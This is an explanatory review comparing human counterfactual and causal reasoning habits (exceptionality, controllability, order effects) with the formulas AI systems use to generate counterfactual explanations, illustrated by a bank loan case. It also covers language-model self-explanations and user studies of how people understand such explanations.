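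In another game, the player needed at least one orange ball and one purple ball. The player drew one orange ball, from an urn where 95% of the balls were orange, and two purple balls, from urns where purple was less common. People gave the orange ball the highest rating, although it was the most likely draw of the three. The player had a spare purple ball but only one orange ball. Icard and colleagues' formula matched people's ratings better in this game, with a correlation of 0.98 with the average ratings, compared with 0.80 for the rival formula.

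Rehder, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Alternative Models of Counterfactual Reasoning*, compared four models on a more complicated problem. They taught 47 students how four hormones in mice affect one another, then asked each student for 56 judgments about probabilities, alternatives and causes. The two leading models performed almost equally well, and both combine what actually happened with what usually happens. A model that ignores what actually happened was the best fit for about a fifth of the students. The two leading models had a correlation of about 0.95 with the average causal judgments, but this fell to 0.73 for individual students. All four models used correlation to measure causal strength, so the experiment is better evidence about which alternatives people imagine than about which formula is right.

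I would take from all this that people's causal judgments are much more discerning than a crude preference for the unusual.

But a formula can predict people's judgments even if those judgments are unwise. Icard and colleagues present their formula as a description of how people think, not of what causal strength really is. Their idea of normality also combines what usually happens with what the rules require. In a well-known story, a receptionist runs out of pens after a professor and an administrative assistant each take one. If the rules let only assistants take pens, people tend to name the professor as the cause. Roxborough and Cumby reported in 2009 that people still did this after reading that professors always took pens and assistants never did. The assistant's unusual behaviour would be the better clue for predicting the next shortage, so people seem to have been looking for whoever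 ought to change.

### The cause is not always what people undo

These formulas describe answers to the question "What caused it?", whereas a counterfactual explanation answers "What would have changed it?" David Mandel and Darrin Lehman showed in 1996 that people can answer the two questions differently. In the crash story, readers name the drunk driver as the cause, but when they imagine how the crash could have been avoided, they change the motorist's unusual route.

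Icard and colleagues' formula doesn't explain why people name the drunk driver as the cause but undo the unusual route. If each has a probability of 0.1 and the crash needed both, each scores 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.91. Drunk driving also breaks a rule, so we might lower its 0.1 to 0.01, which gives the driver 0.99 and the route 0.90. The higher score for the driver fits what people say about the cause, but not which event they undo. Mandel and Lehman distinguished causing an outcome from preventing it. The motorist could have prevented the crash by taking his usual route, but he couldn't control the other driver's drinking.

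Deighan and Byrne (2025) found a similar split by changing only the wording of a question about an envelope game like the one Girotto and colleagues used. In the game, a friend picks the envelope with the harder of two sums, can't solve it in her head in 30 seconds and misses out on some chocolates. Participants then completed her best explanation of what happened. When it began "it wouldn't have happened if…", they mentioned her choice of envelope more often than anything outside her control. But when it began "it happened because…", they mentioned things outside her control, such as the time limit, as often as things within it.

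Byrne does not treat either answer as a mistake. In her view, people imagine the same possibilities in both cases but use different cues to choose among them. With "because", they look for strong causes that go together with the outcome, while with "if" they look for the event that is easiest to replace. The other envelope is an obvious replacement for the chosen one.

People show the same difference without a prompt. McEleney and Byrne (2006), in *Spontaneous counterfactual thoughts and causal explanations*, found that people had counterfactual thoughts more often about controllable events than uncontrollable ones, but gave causal explanations more often for unexpected events than expected ones. Participants who wrote diary entries about fictional events also gave far more causal explanations than counterfactual ones. Someone who receives only a counterfactual explanation may therefore still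 want a causal one.

Focusing on controllable events makes sense if the aim is to do better next time. Byrne (2016) notes that counterfactuals prepare people for the future as well as explaining the past, and people can only plan to change what they control. But this defence has limits. In the envelope story, your friend controlled which envelope she chose but couldn't have known which held the easy sum. If she played again with new envelopes, she would have the same even chance whichever she chose, but a pen and paper might help.

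### Does probability explain the order effects?

The temporal order effect is harder to defend as a way of finding causes. In the coin game, neither man's toss was unusual, and the formulas above don't include the order of the tosses, so they give no reason to prefer Cooper's toss to Jones's.

Spellman's theory offers a possible defence of these habits that doesn't depend on mutability. In this theory, people credit each event according to how much it changes the odds of the outcome. Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2012) explain in *When contributions make a difference* that the theory can account for a preference for early events as well as late ones, because the first event in a causal chain may already make the outcome likely.

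For example, say a borrower has a 5% chance of being refused a loan. Losing their job raises this to 72%, and missing a payment as a result raises it to 90%. The lost job adds 67 percentage points and the missed payment only 18, so the lost job gets most of the credit. Spellman's theory uses one rule to explain why people tend to undo the last of several independent events but the first cause in a chain.

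The theory also accounts for some of the preference for unusual events. In Icard and colleagues' notation, Spellman's measure is the probability of the outcome given C, minus its probability beforehand. When the outcome needs both C and the other event, A, this equals P(A) × (1 − P(C)). In the worked example, the rare event scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and the common one 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. But when either event is enough, both score 0.09, so the measure does not predict the reversal that Icard and colleagues found.

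Changes in probability don't fully explain which causes people choose. Mandel reported in 2003 that when someone swallows poison and then dies in a car crash, people name the crash as the cause of death, although the poison had already made death almost certain. People also prefer voluntary actions to physical events as causes, even when both change the probability of the outcome by the same amount.

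Gerstenberg and Lagnado tested the theory with stories about teams of three athletes who perform in turn and need 15 points between them to qualify. As the theory predicts, the third athlete received less credit or blame if the first two had already settled the result. But even then, people gave her more credit, or less blame, for a good performance than for a bad one. In a second experiment, the athletes didn't know each other's scores, and people no longer discounted the third performance. So people care about what the last person knew as well as the odds.

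Even if Spellman is right about why people pick the last event, that doesn't make the last event a good choice. If Cooper had tossed first, people following the same rule would have picked Jones. The rule is even less useful for our bank's decision, because the formula combines all the inputs at once, so the order in which they arose doesn't affect the score.

### From "could have been otherwise" to "should have been otherwise"

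Dale Miller and William Turnbull identified a more worrying error, which they called the counterfactual fallacy. People confuse what might easily not have happened with what ought not to have happened. An action can then seem wrong merely because it is easy to imagine it not happening.

A 1989 experiment by Wells and Gavanski shows how this might work. A taxi driver refuses to take a disabled couple, who drive themselves instead and drown because a bridge has collapsed. In one version the taxi crossed the bridge safely before the collapse, and in the other it also fell into the water. People held the driver more responsible in the first version, where accepting the couple would have saved them, even though his refusal was equally unkind in both. Wells and Gavanski argued that mutability affects responsibility only when there is already something to criticise, such as this refusal.

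In a master's thesis, *The Counterfactual Fallacy*, West (1992) tested whether people make the error even when an action seems blameless. In one experiment, a man drives a snowmobile across a ridge and starts an avalanche that injures a skier. In some versions there was no warning sign and no way to know of the danger. The 60 participants held the man more responsible if he had crossed the ridge as a one-time exception than if he crossed it routinely. The result was the same when there was a warning sign, although someone who routinely ignores a warning is surely no less at fault than someone who ignores it once. An experiment with 88 people, about a fisherman who injures a diver, gave similar results.

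The thesis's other results are less clear. When the man on the snowmobile injured himself instead of a skier, people held him more responsible for routine crossings than for exceptional ones, the reverse of the earlier effect. When West repeated the skier story with different questions, the original effect appeared only where there was no warning sign. In two of his checks on whether the exceptional crossing was easier to mentally undo, at least 90% of people undid the decision to take the dangerous route, and whether the crossing was routine made no systematic difference. People do seem to judge some exceptional actions more harshly, but West didn't establish that mutability is the reason.

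### Which habits deserve correction?

The exceptionality effect is the easiest of these habits to defend as a way to find causes, but only when the unusual event would also raise the risk on other occasions. A dropped match meets this condition, but a scenic route probably doesn't. The case for the action effect is similar but weaker. An action is a good clue to the cause when doing nothing was normal, but an applicant who forgot to answer the bank's letter would be wrong to consider only their actions.

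People who focus on controllable events are looking for what could have prevented the outcome. This is a reasonable guide for someone planning another application, provided they could have known, or can now learn, which choice leads to a better result. It is a poor guide to why the system refused them, because the most important input may be one they could never have changed.

When events are independent, people's tendency to undo the most recent one doesn't help them identify what caused the outcome or what could have prevented it. Their tendency to undo the first cause in a chain is more sensible. If an applicant lost a job and therefore missed a payment, keeping the job would also have prevented the missed payment. A designer therefore has little reason to favour an input just because it is recent. There is better reason to favour an unusual input if the applicant wants to understand the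 refusal, or a controllable one if the applicant wants a different answer next time.

The counterfactual fallacy is a risk even when the chosen input suits the applicant's purpose. "If you had asked for 10, we would have approved the loan" is true and useful advice, but an applicant could easily misread it to mean that asking for 12 was greedy or careless.

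## How do AI explanation systems decide what to change?

Most explanation systems use a formula to find the closest input that gets a different decision. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) trace this approach to the philosopher David Lewis, who analysed counterfactuals in 1973 in terms of the closest possible world. The formulas take little account of which changes people find easy to imagine, although some lead to similar choices.

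### Finding the nearest alternative

With f for the system, x for the applicant's data and x′ for the altered data, the standard problem is:

minimise d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) being the desired decision

Here d is a distance. A common version takes the change in each feature, divides it by that feature's typical spread, and adds up the results:

d(x, x′) = |change in feature 1| ÷ spread of feature 1 + |change in feature 2| ÷ spread of feature 2 + …

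Dividing by the spread puts money and months on a common scale. Wachter and colleagues measured spread by the median absolute deviation. To calculate it for income, we find the median income, work out how far each person's income is from that median, and take the median of those distances. A few very rich applicants barely affect the result.

If f is a neural network, software usually searches for x′ by gradual adjustment. Verma and colleagues give the quantity that it tries to make small:

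λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first part penalizes missing the desired output y′, and the second penalizes changes to the applicant's real data. The software starts near that data, repeatedly makes small changes to the numbers to lower the total penalty, and raises λ until the decision flips.

Our bank's formula is simple enough to solve by hand. Suppose the typical spread among applicants is 10 for income, 4 for debt, 4 for the amount asked and 10 for months since the last missed payment. The four numeric changes then rank as follows:

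| Change that reverses the refusal | Change ÷ spread | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| earn 3 more | 3 ÷ 10 | 0.3 |
| ask for 2 less | 2 ÷ 4 | 0.5 |
| 6 more months since the last missed payment | 6 ÷ 10 | 0.6 |
| owe 6 less | 6 ÷ 4 | 1.5 |

The algorithm therefore suggests that the applicant earn more. It selects income because the bank gives it a large weight and because applicants' incomes differ a lot. A change of one spread in income is worth 2 × 10 = 20 points, compared with 12 for the amount, 10 for the months and 4 for debt. But income can be very hard for any one person to raise even when it varies widely across a population. The ranking also depends on which people the bank uses to calculate the spread. If it used only people in the applicant's occupation, and their incomes had a spread of only 4, the applicant would need to raise their income by 0.75 of a spread, and the algorithm would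 suggest a smaller loan instead.

The applicant would more likely think of changing the amount they requested, which they chose recently, or the missed payment, if they normally pay on time. The formula also penalizes removing something odd exactly as much as adding it, although people find it easier to imagine removing it.

The postcode needs separate treatment because it has no numerical spread. Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova (2026), in *ElliCE*, describe a distance that adds a fixed amount when a category changes, with a weight that the designer can adjust. If our bank's designer set the amount for a different postcode at 0.2, the algorithm would name the postcode, but at 1 the postcode would rank fourth out of five. A setting that applicants never see could therefore determine whether the explanation reveals the bank's most questionable rule.

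### Adding conditions

The nearest alternative is often poor advice, so researchers have added further terms to the formula.

**Sparsity** means changing few features. The distance above tends to produce sparse explanations, but many systems add up squared differences instead, which favours small changes to every feature. In the loan case, the nearest alternative would then be an income of 31.82, a debt of 9.85, a request for 11.56 and a last missed payment 4.91 months ago. This is correct but unlikely to help an applicant. A sparsity term adds a penalty for each feature that changes, on the grounds that people find shorter explanations easier to understand.

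**Plausibility** means staying close to real data. Verma and colleagues describe a penalty for alternatives unlike anything in the training data. In *Counterfactual Training*, Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026) compare the alternative specifically with people who got the desired outcome. An applicant who follows the advice should end up with a credit profile like those of customers who repaid their loans. Suppose few approved customers with an income of 33 have borrowed as much as 12, so the system adds a penalty of 0.6 for earning more. If the penalty for the smaller request is 0.1, the totals become 0.9 for earning more and 0.6 for asking for less, and the system recommends asking for less instead.

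**Actionability** means ruling out features that the person cannot change, such as age. If our bank treated income and postcode as fixed, the algorithm would suggest asking for 10. This is probably more useful to the applicant, but the explanation will never mention the postcode. Verma and colleagues point out that a model is biased if changing a legally sensitive feature changes its decision, so a constraint meant to improve advice can hide evidence of bias from an auditor.

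People also differ in what they can change. In *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) propose asking applicants beforehand which features they cannot change and how hard the others would be to change. The system then multiplies each feature's cost by its difficulty. If our applicant rated income 1.5 and everything else 1, the system would still suggest earning more, at a cost of 0.45. It would suggest a smaller loan only if income were rated more than 1⅔ times as hard to change as the rest. Budde and colleagues found that difficulty ratings did not prevent recommendations involving people's least preferred features. Excluding features respects people's limits, but it made the recommendations less plausible and more likely to fail.

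Altmeyer and colleagues instead change the model itself. During training, they generate counterfactuals and penalise the model when these look unrealistic, while protecting features such as age. In their illustration, a conventionally trained lending model is about equally sensitive to age and debt, and the retrained model is relatively less sensitive to age. Across their experiments, the changes needed to reach the desired decision without altering protected features became 19% smaller on average. The method affects decisions as well as explanations, since a model that relies less on age will approve different people.

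**Diversity** means offering alternatives that differ from one another. An algorithm asked for three alternatives might otherwise return incomes of 33, 33.1 and 33.2, rather than an income of 33, a request for 10 and a wait of six months. *Towards Feasible Counterfactual Explanations* (Salimi, Wiratunga and colleagues, 2023) objects that this leaves users to work out which option is feasible, which takes considerable mental effort. Diversity also lets users' own habits influence the explanation again, because they decide which alternative to dwell on.

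**Robustness** means that the advice should still work if the model changes. Banks retrain their models regularly, and many different models may fit the same data almost equally well. Turbal and colleagues approximate this set of models and require the alternative to succeed under every model in it. In effect, the applicant must clear the threshold by a margin, which is larger where the models' scores differ more. If the least favourable model scored our applicant 2 points lower, they would need to earn 34 instead of 33.

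**Causal recourse** takes account of what an action leads to. The formulas so far treat features as separate dials, but in life changing one often changes others. Budde and colleagues write the problem in terms of a set of actions A:

minimise cost(A), subject to the system approving x′, where x′ is the applicant's data after A and all its effects

Only the changes the applicant makes directly count towards the cost. Suppose our applicant would put half of any extra income towards their debt. Earning 2.4 more adds 4.8 points directly, and the resulting fall of 1.2 in debt adds another 1.2, for the necessary total of 6. The cost is 0.24 instead of 0.3. This method needs a causal model of how the features affect one another, and a wrong model would produce wrong advice.

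### Comparing the terms with human habits

AI researchers have known about the psychology for some time. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reviewed research on which events people mentally undo and listed abnormality, intention, time and controllability as the key criteria. The table pairs the usual terms with the closest human habit.

| Term in the formula | Closest human habit |
|---|---|
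| plausibility | changing exceptional events |
| actionability | changing controllable events |
| causal recourse | undoing the first cause in a chain |
| robustness | looking for causes that would hold in other circumstances |
| distance, sparsity, diversity | no close match |
| no term | changing the most recent of several independent events |
| no term | changing actions more than inactions |

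Plausibility and the exceptionality effect both favour what is normal, but they use different standards of normality. The algorithm compares the applicant with other customers, whereas Mr Jones's scenic route was exceptional compared with his own routine. Someone who has never borrowed more than 5 may see a request for 12 as the obvious thing to undo, even if 12 is an ordinary loan for the bank. Plausibility also constrains the result of a change much more than the choice of what to change. The resemblance to the exceptionality effect may be weakest for the result, because people in Dixon and Byrne's card game often replaced one unusual bet with another.

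Actionability concerns what the applicant can do next, while "if only" thoughts about controllable events concern what they could have done. The amount requested fits both, because the applicant could have asked for a different amount and still can. The missed payment fits only the second, because the applicant could have paid on time but can't change that now.

Causal recourse seems to match people better. Budde and colleagues note that it often finds easier recommendations by acting on features early in the causal order, and people likewise tend to undo the first event in a causal chain. The reasons differ, though, because the algorithm acts early so that one action improves several features. It would not select an early cause that was hard to change.

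The temporal order effect and the action effect have no counterpart in these algorithms because the data omit the information these effects depend on. A lender's table has one column per feature and does not record which value arose last or whether the applicant did something to produce it. "Months since the last missed payment" involves time, but the algorithm handles it like any other number. The algorithm treats asking for a smaller loan and waiting as changes in a column, although only the first is an action. A causal model does distinguish actions from their effects, but these are actions the applicant might take in future, so it still does not treat their past actions differently.

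The format may also affect people who write explanations. Salimi and colleagues gave 33 students the changes that an algorithm had recommended for refused loans and asked them to write advice for the applicants. Only 4 of the 108 pieces of advice used inventive action verbs, such as "pay off" or "negotiate". Most of the advice was to increase or decrease something, often without the amount. Some of the students had seen sample sentences worded this way, so we can't attribute the wording to the table alone.

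People often state a counterfactual by removing an event, as in "if only he hadn't stopped for a drink", whereas algorithms tend to specify a replacement, such as an income of 33. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* gives a strict test for explanations that only remove a fact: the decision must change no matter what value replaces the removed fact. "If you hadn't asked for 12" fails, because the bank would also have refused 11. Of the five single facts in our loan case, only the listed postcode passes, assuming that the bank sorts postcodes only into listed and unlisted. The paper proves that no method can supply an explanation of this kind for every decision, so a system that must always give an answer needs to relax the test or specify replacements.

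### When a language model writes the counterfactual

Language models now make some of these choices. *Show Me How* (Bhattacharya, Vanherwegen and Verbert, 2025) describes a chatbot that advises people on their risk of heart disease. A conventional algorithm generates several counterfactuals from actionable features, and fixed rules can filter out absurd ones, such as advice that an overweight young patient should exercise less. A language model then helps the user choose among the rest and puts the advice into ordinary words. The language model's tendencies could therefore influence which alternative the user hears about.

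**Some evidence suggests that language models share human biases about action.** *MoCa* (2023) set out to compare models with people on causal and moral judgments, using stories that varied in what was normal, whether someone acted and the order of events. *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning* (2025) uses the same factors to try to make models reason more like people.

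The most detailed recent evidence concerns omission bias, a preference for doing nothing. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 218 moral dilemmas, each in two versions. In one dilemma, you have hit a deer with your car and a friend can put it out of its misery. In the first version, the friend waits for your word, and the question is "Will you have your friend do it?" In the second, the friend will go ahead unless you stop them, and the question is "Will you stop your friend?" A model that answers "no" to both is consistent only in preferring inaction, because its answers leave the deer to suffer in the first version and let it die in the second.

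The 13 models did this in between 6% and 55% of dilemmas. Within each of three model families, the larger model did it less often, as with Llama 3.1, where the rate was 49% for the version with 8 billion parameters and 11% for the one with 70 billion. These figures probably overstate the bias in everyday use, because Lee and colleagues selected dilemmas on which different moral theories disagreed. The eight models in their main experiment averaged 30% on the selected dilemmas and 17% on a random sample from the full pool. Lee and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Cheung and colleagues, which used 13 pairs of stories and found stronger omission bias in language models than in people.

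When Lee and colleagues told the eight models to imagine the same situation with the default reversed before giving a final answer, the average rate of bias rose from 30% to 57%. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 14%, but the models then chose to intervene in both versions of 14% of dilemmas, up from 6%.

Omission bias is related to the action effect, but it concerns which option to choose rather than which past event to undo, so a model could have one without the other. A direct test of mutability would give language models stories like that of Mr Jones's drive home, ask them to complete "if only", and count how often they change each event. No such test has been found for any of the four habits. A good one would need new stories, since the classic ones and the results of studies that used them are probably in the models' training data.

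**A counterfactual that sounds human may not be true of the model.** It is not even obvious what a language model "would have" written. Such a model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, by calculating a probability for each candidate and then drawing one at random. Suppose a model wrote that its favourite colour was blue, the colour of the sea, and we want to know how it would have continued after "purple". If we change the word and let the model carry on, it makes new random draws, and we can't separate the effect of the change from luck. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, solve this by reusing the original random numbers. At each step, their method picks the token with the highest value of

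log(probability) + random noise

and changes only the probabilities. The original token therefore wins again unless the change has made some rival relatively more likely. With this method, the model continued that purple is the colour of lavender.

Reusing the noise can mislead when the same token means different things in different situations. In an example from *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025), an agent playing a text adventure meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. If it had met a lion in the jungle, option 2 would have meant facing the lion, but the noise would still favour "2". Pona and colleagues carry over the meaning of the choice, in this case caution, instead of the token. Someone then has to decide which aspects of the meaning to carry over, which is again a problem of selection.

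In practice, people usually ask the model what would have changed its answer. Mayne and colleagues tested this with seven models on small tables of data about incomes, house prices and heart disease. They collected each model's prediction for every combination of features, so they knew exactly where its answers flipped. When they asked for a counterfactual, the models usually gave one that worked but changed far more than necessary. OpenAI's o3 always gave one that worked, but when it had to alter a house so that it would predict a price above $1.5 million, 46% of its answers set every feature to its maximum. When Mayne and colleagues asked for the smallest change that would work, the models often changed too little. On the income data, the share of counterfactuals that worked fell from 97% to 36%. One possible cause is that the models don't try to predict their own answers. DeepSeek-R1 70B,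 whose reasoning the researchers read, wrote about the decision boundary of some outside model instead.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and larger models appear to do better on some tasks. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to edit film reviews and pairs of sentences so that their own classification would change. With each doubling in model size, the share of edits that changed the classification rose by 12 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues found no clear advantage for more capable models, but their task was harder in one respect. To find the smallest sufficient change to a house, a model must know quite precisely how it would answer, whereas replacing "terrible" with "great" is enough to change the classification of many reviews.

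Kalyvas and colleagues also found that explanations that seem natural can be less accurate. In one condition, the models first identified the reasons for their answer and then edited those parts of the text. Their edits overlapped more with the passages that people had marked as evidence, but flipped the models' answers less often.

More encouragingly, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) argues that models' explanations of themselves help predict how they will behave on altered questions, although for one model, Qwen3-32B, the benefit shrank as the questions moved further from the original. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) make the change and run the model again instead of relying on its own explanation. In one case, Gemma 3 misdescribed the output of a piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. When an investigating AI agent renamed two inputs from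 "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. Karvonen and colleagues then trained models on thousands of such results, and the models became better at predicting which edits would change their own behaviour, including in kinds of test not used in training.

A bank could run the same check if a language model refused our applicant and explained that it would have approved the loan if they had not missed a payment. The applicant would probably find this convincing, because a missed payment is the sort of event that people imagine undoing. The bank could test whether the explanation is true by resubmitting the application without the missed payment several times, each in a new conversation.

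## Do explanations that match people's habits help them understand AI decisions?

Psychologists sometimes use the term "fault lines" for events that people readily imagine happening differently. In 2019, Ruth Byrne and Tim Miller each encouraged AI researchers to build explanations around these events. For example, an applicant who is already thinking "if only I had asked for less" should find it easy to follow an explanation about the amount, but may need more effort to follow one about a slightly higher income.

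An explanation can succeed because people like it and feel that they understand the decision, or because they can use it, for instance to predict what the system will decide in another case. User studies measure both, and the results for the two often differ.

User studies of counterfactual explanations were rare until recently. *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) cites a review of 117 papers on these explanations, of which 21% reported any test with users and about 7% tested a specific property of the method. Of the four habits, researchers have come closest to testing the preference for controllable events. They have also tested whether counterfactuals help more than causal explanations, and whether it matters how close, plausible or desirable the alternative is.

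### Feeling informed and being informed

Warren and colleagues recruited 127 people online to try SafeLimit, an imaginary app that judges whether someone is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. It uses five facts: units drunk, body weight, time spent drinking, gender, and whether the person's stomach was full or empty. In the first half, participants guessed the app's answer for 40 people and saw the answer after each guess. One group also received a counterfactual explanation, for example that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units instead of 4. A second group received a causal explanation, for example that John was over the limit because he drank 4 units, and a third saw only the app's answer. In the second half, everyone guessed 40 new cases without feedback or explanations.

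The table gives each group's accuracy over both halves, and its average total score on questionnaires about satisfaction and trust.

| Explanation | Correct predictions | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| causal | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| result only | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

People who received counterfactuals predicted the app's answers better than people who saw only the result, but only by about two correct answers in every 40. They did not do significantly better than people who received causal explanations, although they were much more satisfied and trusting.

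People rated counterfactuals higher than causal explanations for satisfaction and trust, but not significantly higher than the bare result. Much of the lead over causal explanations came from how low those explanations scored. Warren and colleagues suggest this is because someone who can already see that John drank 4 units learns no new number from "because he drank 4 units", whereas the counterfactual adds that 3 units would have changed the answer. People may have preferred counterfactuals because they contained more information, not because they resembled human thinking.

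In *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, Celar and Byrne (2023) made the two kinds of explanation more alike. Their counterfactuals said that Zoe would have been over the limit if she had drunk "more" units, and their causal explanations said that she was under it because she drank "few". Participants rated the helpfulness of 16 explanations one at a time, then judged 16 new cases without explanations. Half of the participants used SafeLimit. The others used ChemSafe, an imaginary app that used the same numbers but labelled them with unfamiliar chemical safety terms, such as pH and exposure duration.

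Celar and Byrne ran four experiments of this kind. In two, participants predicted the app's answer, and in the other two they imagined that the data described their own situation and decided whether to drive or handle the chemical. The app was always right in the first two experiments and always wrong in the last two.

| Participants | Task | App | Which explanation seemed more helpful? | Which led to more accurate answers? |
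|---|---|---|---|---|
| 177 | predict the app | right | counterfactual | no difference |
| 173 | make own decision | right | counterfactual, but not significantly | counterfactual |
| 184 | predict the app | wrong | no difference | no difference |
| 186 | make own decision | wrong | no difference | no difference |

In the first experiment, as in Warren and colleagues' work, people preferred counterfactuals but did not predict any better with them. The second experiment is the best evidence that counterfactuals have benefits beyond being liked. Celar and Byrne think that people may use the extra possibility in a counterfactual when making their own choices, since that is what "if only" thoughts are usually for.

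The advantage was small, though, and it depended on the case. Counterfactuals led to better decisions on eight of the 16 cases and worse ones on six. They helped when the person in the case was under the limit ("He would have been over the limit if…"), while causal explanations helped when the person was over it ("He was over the limit because…"). In both situations, the more successful explanation was the one that mentioned the bad outcome.

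This result is slightly awkward for lending, where counterfactuals usually go to people who have just had a bad outcome. If the same pattern held for loans, a refused applicant might learn more from a "because" explanation. But applicants want to find a way to be approved, whereas drivers want to avoid being over the limit, so mentioning the good outcome may be more useful to applicants. It is too early to redesign refusal letters based on this result.

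The last two experiments suggest how much people rely on what they already know. People agreed with the familiar alcohol app's wrong answers only 42% or 43% of the time, because they went by their own knowledge of alcohol. With the unfamiliar chemical app, they agreed with wrong answers 52% or 53% of the time, which is close to chance. Even when the chemical app was right, they matched it in only 56% or 57% of cases. Celar and Byrne mention finance as an area where people may have few prior beliefs. If so, an applicant who reads a few explanations from a bank is more like a user of the chemical app than a user of the alcohol app, and we shouldn't expect them to learn much about the bank's formula.

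**Categories were easier to learn than quantities.** When people imagine how an event could have turned out differently, they rarely change a quantity, so Warren and colleagues tested whether people also understand categories and quantities differently. Participants became more accurate between the first and second halves of the experiment when they considered gender or a full stomach, but not when they considered units, weight or drinking time. The number of values to keep track of may explain this better than the difference between categories and quantities. In the experiment, drinking time had 60 different values, weight had 36 and gender had two.

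This finding could matter because most algorithms treat the two kinds of input alike. In our loan case, it favours the postcode, which is either listed or not, over the four numerical inputs. However, the improvement was similar for people who received no explanation. The finding therefore shows that people learn some features more easily than others, but not that explanations work better when they mention those features.

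### Close, plausible and better alternatives

Two experiments used a game called Alien Zoo, in which players try to discover a rule they can have no prior beliefs about. Each player feeds a pack of aliens by choosing up to six leaves from each of five plants, and the mixture determines whether the pack grows or shrinks. The game has 12 rounds, and after every second round the player sees which choices would have given a different result.

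*Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022) compared two ways to choose these alternatives. One group saw the closest mixture that would have done better. The other saw a "plausible" one, taken from the system's training data. Under the growth rule, more leaves of plant 2 helped only if the player also chose one or two leaves of plant 4, or at least four leaves of plant 5. Kuhl and colleagues expected the plausible alternatives to work better because they would give players a truer picture of the data.

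Instead, players who saw the closest alternatives built bigger packs, and the difference was significant in the last two rounds. Yet the two groups gave similar ratings for how helpful and usable the explanations were. They were also about equally good at naming the plants that mattered, though only the group with plausible alternatives did so more often than chance. The closest alternatives therefore helped people play well without clearly helping them explain why. The exact size of the difference is uncertain because the analysis covers only 74 of the 100 people recruited. The researchers dropped those who rushed, failed attention checks or kept giving the same answers.

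The result may not count against the idea that explanations should describe normal alternatives. As Kuhl and colleagues point out, nothing is normal or abnormal to a newcomer to an alien zoo. Readers of the crash story knew what an ordinary drive home was like, so they could tell that taking the shore road was unusual. The game's plausible alternatives were normal only in a statistical sense that players couldn't perceive, and they were usually further from what the player had just done. Bank customers may also be unable to tell which alternatives are normal, because they have never seen other customers' finances.

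In their second study, *For Better or Worse*, Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2023) varied the direction of the comparison. They split 161 people into four groups. The first saw choices that would have been better (upward counterfactuals), the second saw choices that would have been worse (downward counterfactuals), the third saw one of each, and the fourth saw only a record of their own choices.

Players who saw better choices did better than those without explanations from the fourth round on, and better than the other two groups by the eighth. Players who saw a mix of better and worse choices also did better than those without explanations, but only in the last five rounds. Players who saw only worse choices did no better than those without explanations. Again, the groups did not differ significantly in how they rated the experience.

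This fits the well-established habit people have of responding to a bad outcome, which is usually to imagine how it could have been better. It also fits the standard explanation of a loan refusal, which describes what would have led to approval. For an approved applicant, however, a counterfactual can only describe what would have led to refusal. Kuhl and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people with good outcomes preferred a ranking of the important features to this kind of "downward" counterfactual.

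Players who saw better choices did not necessarily understand the rule better, however. They could copy the suggested mixture, whereas players shown a worse one had to work out what to do instead. In a survey after the game about which plants mattered and which didn't, players who had seen better choices got 6.6 of 10 answers right, compared with 5.2 for those who had seen worse ones and 6.7 for those who had seen no explanations. The 6.7 is probably too high, because the analysis left out people who answered "I do not know", as many in the no-explanation group did. Still, the game seems to be a better test of whether an explanation gives useful advice than of whether it helps people understand.

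In both games, people's ratings of the explanations also didn't match how much the explanations helped them. SafeLimit's users preferred an explanation that helped them no more than the alternative. The zookeepers did noticeably better with one kind of explanation but didn't rate it any higher. A company that chose its explanations by surveying customers could easily miss the most useful ones.

### Changes within a person's control

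Lara Kirfel and Alice Liefgreen argued in 2021 that people perceive a counterfactual explanation differently depending on whether they can act on it. This ability to act is the closest that research on AI explanations comes to people's habit of mentally undoing controllable events, although it usually concerns what someone can do next rather than what they could have done.

Langer and Valera (2024), in *Leveraging Actionable Explanations to Improve People's Reactions to AI-based Decisions*, asked 138 people to imagine that AI systems at five banks had all refused them a home loan. One bank gave no reason. Two named a cause, either an insufficient bank balance or an insufficient income. The other two advised that either a 10% higher income or a 10% smaller loan would improve the applicant's chances.

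Participants rated the decision as fairer, the explanation and procedure as better, and the bank as more attractive when they got any explanation rather than none. Advice raised these ratings more than naming a cause for the decision did. Participants also agreed that borrowing less would be easier to do than earning more. But advice to borrow less did not make the decision seem any fairer than advice to earn more, and it made the bank less attractive.

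So people liked advice, but didn't always prefer the easiest advice. This may be partly because the example was a home loan. Someone who has found a house needs a certain sum to buy it, so a loan that is 10% too small may be no use, however easy it is to request. "Actionable" can mean that a person is able to make a change, or that the change would still get them what they wanted. Advice about income can also cause offence. Langer and Valera describe a study by Singh and colleagues in which some participants thought it impolite to tell people to raise their income by changing jobs.

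All this evidence consists of ratings of imaginary letters, and Langer and Valera did not test whether anyone understood the banks' decisions. They had planned to include a letter that gave the size of the loan as the cause, but by mistake participants saw the letter about the bank balance instead. We therefore can't tell from the study whether the difference between naming a cause and giving advice is larger for loan size than for income.

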